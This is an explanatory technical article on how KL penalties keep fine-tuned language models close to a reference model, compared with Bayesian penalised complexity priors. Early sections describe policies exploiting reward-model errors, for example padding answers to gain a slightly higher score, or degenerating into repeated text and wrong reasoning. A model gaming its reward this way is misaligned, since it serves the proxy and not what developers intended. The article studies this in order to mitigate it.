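# Penalised complexity priors and KL penalties for keeping fine-tuned models close to a reference model

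## Why fine-tuned models are held close to a reference model

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a purpose, such as answering questions helpfully or solving math problems. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, a scoring rule called a reward grades the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier version, called the reference model. They measure this movement with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

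Bayesian statisticians also use KL divergence for a similar purpose. *Penalising model component complexity* (Simpson, Rue and colleagues, 2014) introduced penalised complexity (PC) priors, which discourage a statistical model from departing from a simpler version of itself without good evidence. The penalty depends on the square root of the KL divergence, and the user sets its strength by stating how large a departure would be surprising.

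### Policies and imperfect rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for selecting actions. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) treats the language model as the policy, the response as its action, and the reward as a number that depends on the prompt and the response. The policy in training is π. The reference policy, π0, is a frozen model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning began.

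Fine-tuning can greatly change how a model responds. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives two models the same opening words about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only to predict text, names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about the governor of Florida, faith-based organisations and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been fine-tuned, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

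The reward rarely captures everything its designers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". Suppose a reward model gives a correct, concise answer a score of 1.00 and, through a small error, gives a padded version 1.01. The policy that maximises expected reward produces the padded version every time. An error of 10 would do the same harm, because unrestricted maximisation depends only on which score is highest.

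Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that even with a flawless reward, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or on the few that tie for best. They call this distribution collapse, and they cite cases of lost fluency and diversity in translation, dialogue and code generation. They argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation, where one good answer might seem enough, because it lets users measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor.

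The symptoms can be crude. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. The reference policy mostly avoids these faults because its earlier training has given it fluent language and some ability to follow instructions. Training therefore maximises expected reward minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence from π0, so a response that the reference policy would almost never give needs a high reward to become likely.

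*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a wrong reward can move the policy but does not correct the reward. The same paper points to large training runs for reasoning that dropped the penalty, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. Such a rule is usually harder to exploit than a reward model, and good reasoning may have to look quite different from anything the reference policy would write. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still include a KL penalty as of 2026. The case for staying close seems strongest where the reward is a rough proxy and the developers have good reason to trust the reference policy.

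### KL divergence and the distance d

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken over samples from the first. For one prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

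Take a task with two outcomes, success and failure. The reference policy succeeds with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning raises this to 0.5. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx 0.805-0.294\approx 0.51\ \text{nats}.$$

A language model has too many possible responses to compute this sum exactly, so training code estimates it. As Lambert shows, the code samples a response from the model in training, computes its log-probability under both models and subtracts one from the other. The average of these differences over many samples approaches the KL divergence.

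The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the example gives about 0.37 nats instead of 0.51, and the difference can be much larger. In the direction used for fine-tuning, raising the probability of a response from one in a million under the reference policy to one half gives a divergence of about 6.2 nats. Lowering it from one half to one in a million gives only about 0.69 nats. The penalty is therefore large for acquiring a behaviour the reference policy hardly ever showed, and fairly small for losing one it showed often. This means that a KL penalty may not preserve the reference policy's good behaviour.

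PC priors use the same direction, with the more flexible model first, and convert the result to

$$d=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

In the example, d is √(2 × 0.51), or about 1.01. Simpson and colleagues call d a distance but warn that it is not a metric, because it is asymmetric, like KL divergence. Simpson explains the square root in a later blog post, *Priors part 4* (2022). KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance for small changes, so a prior that used KL itself as the distance would rise too sharply and might penalise too much. The factor of 2 only tidies the algebra.

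Some further values for the same task, with the reference policy always at 0.1, show the difference between the scales:

| Success probability after fine-tuning | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.00054 | 0.033 |
| 0.12 | 0.0021 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.87 |

Doubling a small step, from one percentage point to two, roughly quadruples the KL divergence and roughly doubles d. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.51 nats to the KL divergence and 1.01 to d. Going on from 0.5 to 0.9 adds another 1.25 nats but only 0.86 to d.

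A standard inequality, which Simpson cites in the post, implies that the probability of any event differs by at most d/2 between the two distributions. In the example, this bound is about 0.505 and the true change is 0.4. For a language model, the guarantee covers only the prompts on which someone has measured d, which is a serious restriction when the concern is how the model behaves on other prompts.

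### How a prior acts as a penalty

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the unknown parameters before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each value of the parameters. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, which describes what the analyst believes after seeing the data. The parameter value with the highest posterior density is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

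Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. For parameters θ,

$$\log p(\theta\mid\text{data})=\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)+\text{constant}.$$

If the prior density falls as θ moves away from some favoured value, the log-prior acts as a penalty for distance from that value, and the MAP estimate maximises fit minus this penalty. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same form, with reward in place of fit.

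The usual textbook example is a Gaussian prior, which *Enhancing Transfer Learning with Flexible Nonparametric Posterior Sampling* (2024) describes centring on a network's pretrained weights. Its logarithm subtracts (θ − θ0)²/2σ² from the log-likelihood, where θ0 is the pretrained value and σ is the width of the prior. Suppose a pretrained weight is 2.0 and the new data alone would put it at 3.0 with a standard error of 1. The MAP estimate is 2.5 if σ = 1 but 2.2 if σ = 0.5, because a narrower prior gives a stronger penalty. The shape of the prior also determines the shape of the penalty, so an exponential prior on the distance d, as used in PC priors, subtracts λd, where λ is a constant rate.

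KL-penalised fine-tuning only loosely resembles MAP estimation under a penalised complexity prior. A MAP estimate keeps only the peak of the posterior, whereas Bayesians normally want the whole distribution. A reward is not a likelihood unless one treats it as evidence, as Korbak and colleagues do, with the reference policy as the prior and the ideal fine-tuned policy as the posterior. Their prior is a distribution over responses, but the prior of Simpson and colleagues is a distribution over a flexibility parameter, which controls how far a model can depart from its simplest form. A result about one kind of prior does not necessarily apply to the other.

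"Base model" also has different meanings in the two literatures. In work on language models it usually means a pretrained model before any fine-tuning, like the Llama model in Lambert's example. For Simpson and colleagues it means the simplest member of a family of models, such as a model in which all groups share the same average. A reference policy need not be a base model in either sense. It has often been through instruction training already, and with billions of weights it is not simple. Fine-tuned models are held close to it because people trust it. Nalisnick, Gordon and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Predictive Complexity Priors*, use "reference model" for what Simpson and colleagues call the base model.

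### A comparison that nobody has run

The question is whether penalising d, at a rate the user sets, would control drift better than penalising KL divergence. Drift is any change in behaviour from the reference policy, including changes the training task does not measure. "Better" could mean less unwanted change for the same improvement at the task, or that developers can more easily choose a sensible penalty strength before training. A method might achieve only one of these.

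As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare PC priors directly with KL penalties. The closest is *A penalized complexity prior for deep Bayesian transfer learning* (Abba, Williams and Reich, 2022), which put a PC prior on a network's departure from its pretrained weights and tested it against freezing layers, ordinary fine-tuning and a more conventional prior. The networks were small and predicted numerical quantities such as a material's band gap, and the experiments included no language model or KL penalty. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) gave a way to set the scale of a Gaussian prior on a language model's weight update before fine-tuning begins. PC priors are appealing in practice for a similar reason, but the paper tested neither a PC prior nor a KL penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties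 of different forms and reported that one based on chi-squared divergence, another measure of difference between distributions, often led to higher true reward than one based on KL. The form of a penalty can evidently matter, but this result is not evidence about the square root in particular.

The existing evidence is indirect. Algebra can establish exactly how the two penalties differ, but not which suits a language model. Statisticians have tested PC priors in simulations where they know the right answer, which they would not know in fine-tuning. Experiments with neural networks, including those of Nalisnick and colleagues, test whether related priors improve predictions, not whether they limit drift. Studies of language models come closest to the practical concern but use ordinary KL penalties, or none. In one of these, *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that the amount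 a model forgot depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its starting point, measured on the new task. If that holds widely, KL divergence tracks something worth controlling, and the question is how steeply the penalty should rise with it. Taking the square root will not help if the finding fails for the behaviours that matter most, because d is computed from the KL divergence.

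## How a penalised complexity prior is built

A PC prior needs a model that contains a simpler model as a special case. Suppose a statistician compares average test scores in 50 schools. The simplest model gives every school the same true average. In a more flexible model, each school's true average differs from the overall average by a random amount, called a random effect. The standard deviation σ of these amounts controls how much the schools differ, and at σ = 0 the flexible model becomes the simple one.

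Simpson and colleagues call σ a flexibility parameter and the model at σ = 0 the base model. Many parameters are not flexibility parameters. Simpson points out in *Priors part 4* that changing the mean of a distribution shifts it without making it more complex. He also excludes the standard deviation of the noise within each group. Setting that to zero would mean that all pupils in a school score exactly alike, which hardly anyone would want as a default.

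Simpson and colleagues devised penalised complexity priors because they needed default priors for users of R-INLA, the Bayesian analysis software they develop. They were unhappy with the common habit of copying a prior from an earlier paper, whose problem may have been quite different. So they wrote down four principles that determine a prior once the user supplies one piece of information about scale.

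### The four principles

A penalised complexity prior is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler model until the data give enough support for a more complex one. The prior density should therefore be highest at the base model and fall as complexity increases.

Simpson and colleagues measure complexity by the KL divergence from the flexible model to the base model, KL(flexible‖base), which they interpret as the information lost by using the base model in place of the flexible one. They put the prior on the corresponding distance d. They accept that d is asymmetric because they only want to know how much more complex a model is than its base. They compare d to walking time in a hilly city, where going up takes longer than going down.

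Next comes constant-rate penalisation. Write p_d for the prior density of the distance. For some constant r between 0 and 1, the density must satisfy

$$\frac{p_d(d+\delta)}{p_d(d)}=r^{\delta}\qquad\text{for all } d,\delta\ge 0.$$

This condition leaves only one family of densities. Setting d = 0 gives p_d(δ) = p_d(0) r^δ. If λ = −ln r, then r^δ = e^{−λδ}, so the density at any distance d is p_d(0)e^{−λd}. Its integral from zero to infinity is p_d(0)/λ, which must equal one, so p_d(0) = λ and

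$$p_d(d)=\lambda e^{-\lambda d}.$$

This is the exponential distribution with rate λ. With λ = 2, increasing d by 0.5 multiplies the density by e^{−1}, or about 0.37, whether d goes from 0 to 0.5 or from 3 to 3.5. If d has a maximum, the distribution is cut off there and rescaled to integrate to one.

The main argument for a constant rate is that any other decreasing density has a point where its bulk gives way to its tail, as Simpson notes in *Priors part 4*, and the user will rarely know enough about d to say where that point should be. Some experience also supports the choice. Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2017) mention in *You Just Keep on Pushing My Love over the Borderline*, their reply to critics, that a half-normal prior on d, which has a lighter tail, led to under-fitting.

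To get a prior on the flexibility parameter itself, call it ξ, one changes variables:

$$p(\xi)=\lambda e^{-\lambda d(\xi)}\left|\frac{\partial d(\xi)}{\partial \xi}\right|.$$

The derivative is there because a small step in ξ may cover a lot of distance in one region and very little in another.

The rate λ is still missing, and the principle of user-defined scaling supplies it. The user picks a quantity Q(ξ) that means something in the application, a value U that would be surprisingly large, and a small probability α, and states that

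$$\Pr(Q(\xi)>U)=\alpha.$$

If Q increases with the distance d from the base model, Q exceeds U exactly when d exceeds some value d_U. Under an exponential distribution with rate λ, the probability that d exceeds d_U is e^{−λd_U}. Setting this equal to α gives λ = −ln(α)/d_U.

### The prior for variation between groups

In the schools example, the base model puts all its probability on a departure of exactly zero. This causes a difficulty, because the KL divergence from any Gaussian with σ > 0 to such a point mass is infinite. Simpson and colleagues get round it by replacing the point mass with a very narrow Gaussian and taking a limit. If the narrow Gaussian has standard deviation ε, then for one school

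$$d(\sigma)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}-1-\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}}\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}\quad\text{when }\epsilon\text{ is much smaller than }\sigma.$$

With ε = 0.01, the distance is 49.9 at σ = 0.5 and 99.9 at σ = 1, so doubling σ very nearly doubles d. Having 50 independent schools multiplies every distance by √50. As ε shrinks, the distances grow without limit but stay proportional to σ, and since the user sets the rate anyway, the rate can absorb the constant. What remains is an exponential prior on the standard deviation:

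$$p(\sigma)=\lambda e^{-\lambda\sigma}.$$

Bolin, Simas and Xiong (2023), in *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors*, describe this rescaling as a fifth principle not listed with the other four, and find the rescaled distance hard to interpret. This difficulty need not arise in fine-tuning, because the KL divergence stays finite as long as the reference policy gives some probability to every response the new policy can produce.

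For the tail statement, Pr(σ > U) = e^{−λU} = α, so

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln\alpha}{U}.$$

With U = 1 and α = 0.01, λ = −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.605. σ then has a mean of 0.22, a median of 0.15, and a 0.10 probability of exceeding 0.5. The density falls by about 37% for each 0.1 increase in σ.

U and α together determine only one number, λ. Setting the probability of exceeding 2 to 0.01 gives λ ≈ 2.30, and so does setting the probability of exceeding 1 to 0.1. A user who chooses either also accepts the other, along with everything else the exponential shape implies, perhaps without having thought about it.

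It may also be hard to have an opinion about σ. Simpson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that when α = 0.01, the standard deviation of the random effect itself, averaged over the prior for σ, is about 0.31U (exactly √2/λ). They use it in an analysis of heart attacks among 462 men in a high-risk region of South Africa, where the model predicts the log-odds of a heart attack from age, blood pressure and cholesterol. They reasoned that the predicted probabilities would mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.95, which puts the log-odds between −2.94 and 2.94. About 95% of a Gaussian lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the effect should have a standard deviation of 2.94/1.96 = 1.5. Dividing by 0.31 gives U = 4.84, and hence λ ≈ 0.95. They therefore derived λ from a judgement about probabilities and didn't have to choose it directly. If something similar worked for fine-tuning, developers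 could derive the strength of the penalty from a statement about behaviour.

In their experience, the results are almost always insensitive to λ unless the user sets it extremely badly. They give an exception, pooling a small number of medical studies, where there are too few data to outweigh the prior.

### Priors that force overfitting

In an early version of their paper, Simpson and colleagues say that a prior "forces overfitting" if its density is zero at the base model. In the published version, they instead say that a prior forces overfitting if it places "insufficient mass" at the base model. They treat zero density, measured on the scale of d, only as a rule of thumb for detecting this, and they concede that the rule will reject some suitable priors.

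A prior of this kind pulls the posterior towards the flexible model even when the base model is true. The analyst then cannot tell whether the extra flexibility comes from the data or from the prior. The equivalent in fine-tuning would be a prior that gives almost no probability to leaving the model unchanged.

Some very common priors fail the test. Statisticians often describe a Gaussian by its precision τ = 1/σ², which puts the base model at τ = ∞, and give τ a gamma prior, a standard choice for positive quantities that simplifies some computations. Simpson and colleagues prove that any continuous prior on τ with a finite mean has zero density at d = 0, and this includes every ordinary gamma prior.

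A prior with a power-law tail shows why. Suppose the density of τ falls like τ^{−a} for large τ. Changing variables from τ to σ multiplies the density by 2/σ³, so near zero the density of σ behaves like σ^{2a−3}. A finite mean for τ requires a > 2, which makes the exponent greater than 1, so the density vanishes at the base model, σ = 0. The PC prior has a = 3/2, which makes the exponent zero, so its density there is positive and finite. Its mean precision is infinite, as it must be for any of these priors with positive density at the base model. A gamma prior on τ has an exponentially decaying tail, so the density of σ approaches zero faster than any power of σ.

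Simpson and colleagues compare a gamma prior with shape 1 and rate 0.0076 to the PC prior with U = 0.968 and α = 0.01. The probability that σ is below 0.02 is about 9% under the PC prior and about six in a billion under the gamma prior. The importance of this difference depends on the application, since the gamma prior's density for σ peaks at about 0.07, and in many studies a standard deviation of 0.07 would be negligible.

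The same problem affects parameters other than variances. The Student-t distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian and approaches it as the degrees of freedom parameter goes to infinity. Simpson and colleagues show that if this parameter has an exponential prior with mean 10, the prior's density on the distance scale peaks at 17 degrees of freedom and is zero at the Gaussian. So if the data are Gaussian, this prior pulls the estimate towards a heavier-tailed distribution. *A Proper Random Walk Spline Model for Bayesian Smoothing* (2026) has a similar result for a model of smooth curves, in which priors on a range parameter cannot shrink towards the base model if their tails are too light.

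### Changing the parameter

Some analysts prefer to work with the standard deviation, others with the variance or the precision. If each puts a "simple" prior on a favourite parameter, they may reach different conclusions from the same data. The PC construction avoids this because the KL divergence compares two distributions and does not depend on how anyone labels them. The same prior takes these forms:

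| Parameter | Density of the PC prior | σ at the density's peak, for λ = 4.605 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation σ | λe^{−λσ} | 0 |
| Variance v = σ² | λ/(2√v) · e^{−λ√v} | 0 |
| Precision τ = 1/σ² | (λ/2) τ^{−3/2} e^{−λ/√τ} | 0.65 |

All three give σ > 0.5 a probability of 0.10. An exponential prior directly on the variance, with the same condition that σ exceeds 1 with probability 0.01, gives σ > 0.5 a probability of 0.32.

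The last column of the table shows a risk in turning the prior into a penalty. Changing the parameter leaves probabilities the same but can move the peak of the density, because the density is multiplied by a derivative factor. On the precision scale, the peak is at σ = 0.65, a value that σ has only a 5% probability of exceeding. A MAP estimate may therefore depend on the scale, while a full Bayesian analysis gives the same answer on every scale.

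PC priors share their invariance with Jeffreys' prior, which dates from the 1940s and has a density proportional to √I(ξ). The Fisher information I(ξ) measures how sharply the distribution changes as ξ moves. If ξ = 0 is the base model, then KL ≈ ½I(0)ξ² for small ξ, and therefore d ≈ √I(0) ξ. For the success probability of 0.1 in the earlier example, the Fisher information is 1/(0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 11.1, and its square root is 3.33. The approximation therefore gives a distance of about 0.033 for a step of 0.01, and the exact value is also 0.033.

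Putting this approximation into the formula for the prior gives, near the base model,

$$p(\xi)\approx\lambda\sqrt{I(\xi)}\;e^{-\lambda m(\xi)},\qquad m(\xi)=\int_0^{\xi}\sqrt{I(s)}\,ds.$$

Simpson and colleagues call this a "tilted" Jeffreys' prior. The square root of the Fisher information is Jeffreys' density, and the exponential tilts it towards the base model, more strongly for larger λ. The argument holds only for a well-behaved base model, so it does not cover the random effect, whose KL divergence is infinite. It also holds only near the base model, and the two priors can differ a great deal farther away.

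### The choice of base model

The principles do not determine which model should be the base. Sørbye and Rue (2016), in *Penalised complexity priors for stationary autoregressive processes*, work through a case with two reasonable candidates. In a first-order autoregressive process, each value in a time series is φ times the previous value plus noise. The base model could be φ = 0, where successive values are independent, or the limit φ = 1, where nothing changes over time.

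With independence as the base model, a series of n values has

$$d(\phi)=\sqrt{-(n-1)\ln(1-\phi^2)}.$$

When the base model is no change, a limiting argument like the one for random effects gives a distance proportional to √(1 − φ). This distance has a maximum, so the exponential prior on it is truncated. Sørbye and Rue drop the constants from both distances and plot the two priors, both with a rate of 2. The probability that φ > 0.9 is about 4% under the prior based on independence and about 50% under the prior based on no change. Choosing the wrong base model can do far more harm than choosing a somewhat wrong λ.

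The distance from independence also grows with the length of the series, in proportion to √(n − 1). A fixed rate would therefore penalise the same φ more heavily in a longer series. Sørbye and Rue divide the rate by √(n − 1) so that the prior on φ does not depend on the length. Applying the idea to language models would require a similar decision about length, because the KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens.

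### Several parameters at once

With several flexibility parameters, ξ is a vector of n numbers, and many different vectors lie at the same distance from the base model. Simpson and colleagues keep the exponential distribution on d, and spread the probability at each distance uniformly over the surface S_d that contains all the vectors at that distance. The density is

$$p(\boldsymbol\xi)=\frac{\lambda}{|S_{d(\boldsymbol\xi)}|}\,e^{-\lambda d(\boldsymbol\xi)}\,\bigl|\det J(\boldsymbol\xi)\bigr|.$$

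Here |S_d| is the size of the surface, and J is the matrix of derivatives of distance and position on the surface with respect to the original parameters.

The formula is easiest to understand when d is the ordinary length of the vector, which we can call ρ. The surfaces are then spheres, and

$$p(\boldsymbol\xi)=\lambda e^{-\lambda \rho}\,\frac{\Gamma(n/2+1)}{n\,\pi^{n/2}\,\rho^{\,n-1}}.$$

The fraction is one over the surface area of an n-dimensional sphere of radius ρ, where Γ is the gamma function and π here is the usual constant. To sample, one draws ρ from the exponential distribution and moves a distance ρ in a random direction.

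Dividing by the surface area changes the prior greatly when n is large. Without this step, the density would be proportional to e^{−λρ}. Because there is far more volume at large distances than at small ones, the average distance would then be n/λ instead of 1/λ. With 1,000 parameters and λ = 1, that is 1,000 instead of 1. The density of the distance would also be zero at the base model for any n above 1, so by the rule of thumb above, this prior would force overfitting.

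Including the surface area also makes the density of ξ grow without bound as ρ approaches zero when n is above 1. A MAP estimate in these coordinates would then return the base model for any data that are possible under the base model. The multivariate prior therefore seems usable only with the full posterior or a different point estimate, which limits how directly it could become a training penalty.

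Exact formulas exist when the surfaces are spheres or simplexes (the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles), or stretched versions of these, as they are for correlation matrices. In other cases, Simpson and colleagues often approximate the KL divergence with a quadratic function based on the Fisher information at the base model. In the heart-attack analysis, they do this for the shares of the variation due to age, blood pressure and cholesterol, with one third each as the base model. The approximate prior depends on the parameterisation, so the user has to choose a sensible one first. Bolin and colleagues find no practical rule in the original paper for general multivariate models.

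### What the authors claim

Simpson and colleagues claim that their priors are "useful, understandable, conservative and better than doing nothing at all", but not that they are optimal or unique, or that the principles are universal. They state the principles separately partly so that a user can replace one of them, as they do themselves for problems with very many coefficients, most of them near zero, where the exponential tail is too light. They think a user who knows of a better prior for a particular case should use it.

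They also restrict the method to additive hierarchical models, which sum several components, each controlled by a few flexibility parameters. They require that the number of these parameters not grow with the amount of data, and they exclude models with discrete components. Even within these limits, each new type of component needs its own derivation of the distance. *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"* (Robert and Rousseau, 2016) questions how far such imprecise principles can extend beyond specific models.

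A large model can have only a few flexibility parameters. In one example, Simpson and colleagues map deaths from cancer of the larynx in 544 German districts. Every district has its own effect, and a smooth curve relates these deaths to lung cancer mortality. Three flexibility parameters control the overall size of the district effects, the proportion of their variance that follows a spatial pattern, and the smoothness of the curve. Simpson and colleagues put PC priors on these three parameters and infer the district effects from the data.

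A language model with billions of weights could fit this description if one or a few scale parameters governed the typical size of the weight update, much as σ governs the differences between schools. The PC prior would apply to the scale, and the individual weight changes would be inferred during training. Penalising the policy directly by λd is simpler, but it leaves no separate flexibility parameter, and the theory for σ does not automatically apply.

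## How the KL penalty works and how its strength is chosen

For each prompt, fine-tuning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where r(y) is the reward for response y. The KL coefficient β determines how much extra reward a policy needs to justify each nat of divergence from the reference policy π0. If π could be any distribution over responses, algebra would give the best one exactly.

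### The policy that maximises the objective

Take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by e^{r/β}, and divide by a constant Z so that the total is one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The KL divergence from any policy π to this distribution is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\ln Z,$$

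and multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Z does not depend on π, and the last KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this solution to check how close their trained models came to the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) sets out the proof.

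Take the earlier task with two outcomes, where the reference policy succeeds with probability 0.1, and give success a reward of 1 and failure a reward of 0:

| β | Success probability under π\* | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

Lowering β further changes almost nothing, because a policy that always succeeds has no more reward to gain. Dymetman shows that when many responses are correct, π\* approaches a "filtered model" as β approaches zero, which is the reference policy restricted to correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference policy gives one correct proof three times as often as another, so does the filtered model. When β is exactly zero, the filtered model and a policy that repeats a single correct proof score the same on the objective.

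A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case a small β can produce a quite different policy. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible responses, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and almost reproduces the filtered model's proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of the time. Their divergences from the reference policy are about 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064.

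Tilting also reduces the effect of small errors in the reward. In the earlier example, an error of 0.01 made unrestricted maximisation always choose a padded answer over a concise one. With β = 0.1, the same error multiplies the odds of the padded answer by e^{0.1}, an increase of about 11%. An error of 10 would multiply them by e^{100}, so the penalty gives little protection against a large error unless the reference policy almost never produces the response.

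### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior over responses, e^{r/β} as the likelihood and π\* as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues derive the formula by introducing a yes-or-no variable O, which they call optimality. With β = 1 and rewards that are never positive, they set the probability that O = 1, given response y, to e^{r(y)}. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, conditioning on O = 1 means conditioning on the text being inoffensive.

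The total probability of O = 1 is the sum of π0(y)e^{r(y)} over all responses. Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives

$$\ln p(O=1)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The right-hand side is the training objective with β = 1, and it is less than the left-hand side by exactly KL(π‖π\*). Statisticians call this approach variational inference. They use it to approximate a posterior they cannot sample from directly, adjusting a simpler distribution until the gap is as small as possible.

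On this reading, developers make two kinds of mistake. They can define the wrong posterior, because the reward misses something they care about, or they can fail to approximate the right one, and a better optimiser helps only with the second mistake.

The Bayesian reading is less useful for choosing β. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the model of the data determines how strongly an observation counts. A reward has no natural scale of evidence, so someone has to choose 1/β, the number of nats of log-likelihood that one unit of reward is worth. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments they cite, expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

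### Why β does not fix the distance

β is an exchange rate, in units of reward per nat. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on π\* as dividing β by ten, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) accordingly works with the ratio of the two alone. A value of β therefore means little unless one knows the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, so with β = 0.1 a nat cost a tenth of a standard deviation.

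Even with the reward scale fixed, the distance between the best policy and the reference policy depends on what the reference policy already does. In the two-outcome task with β = 0.5, the distance is 0.41 nats if the reference policy's success probability is 0.1. At a success probability of 0.9, there is little left to gain and the distance is 0.06 nats. At 0.001, it is only 0.008 nats, because multiplying such a small probability by e² still leaves it small. When the policy moves only a little, the divergence is approximately the variance of the reward under π0 divided by 2β², so doubling the spread of the rewards quadruples the divergence.

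For a reward that only marks answers right or wrong, Dymetman proposes replacing β with a target success rate μ. If the reference policy succeeds with probability A, the tilting formula gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}-\ln\frac{A}{1-A}.$$

Raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 requires β = 0.23, and raising it from 0.001 to 0.9 requires β = 0.11. As with the tail statement of a PC prior, the developer specifies a meaningful quantity and calculates the coefficient from it. But here that quantity is the desired success rate, whereas a tail statement specifies how much drift would be surprising.

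The penalty also limits how far the best policy can move from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving can raise the expected reward by at most 1, so the KL divergence is at most 1/β nats. With β = 0.1, that is 10 nats for the whole response, or an average of 0.001 nats per token over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. This low limit may partly explain why developers of reasoning models have found the penalty restrictive.

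All this describes the ideal solution, but training usually stops before reaching it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare.

### Fixed coefficients and controllers

The simplest way to choose β is to try several values and keep the one that gives the best model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that human ratings were poor when β was 0 or 2 and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. This kind of search requires training several models and having a reliable way to measure their quality.

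For other tasks, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}-1.$$

Here T is the target and e is the relative error, which the controller keeps between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the current divergence is 9 nats and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the divergence stayed that high, β would double in about 35 updates. For continuations of 24 tokens, the targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text.

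A controller this slow can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested adaptive control with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that the reward began to fall partway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy having already moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

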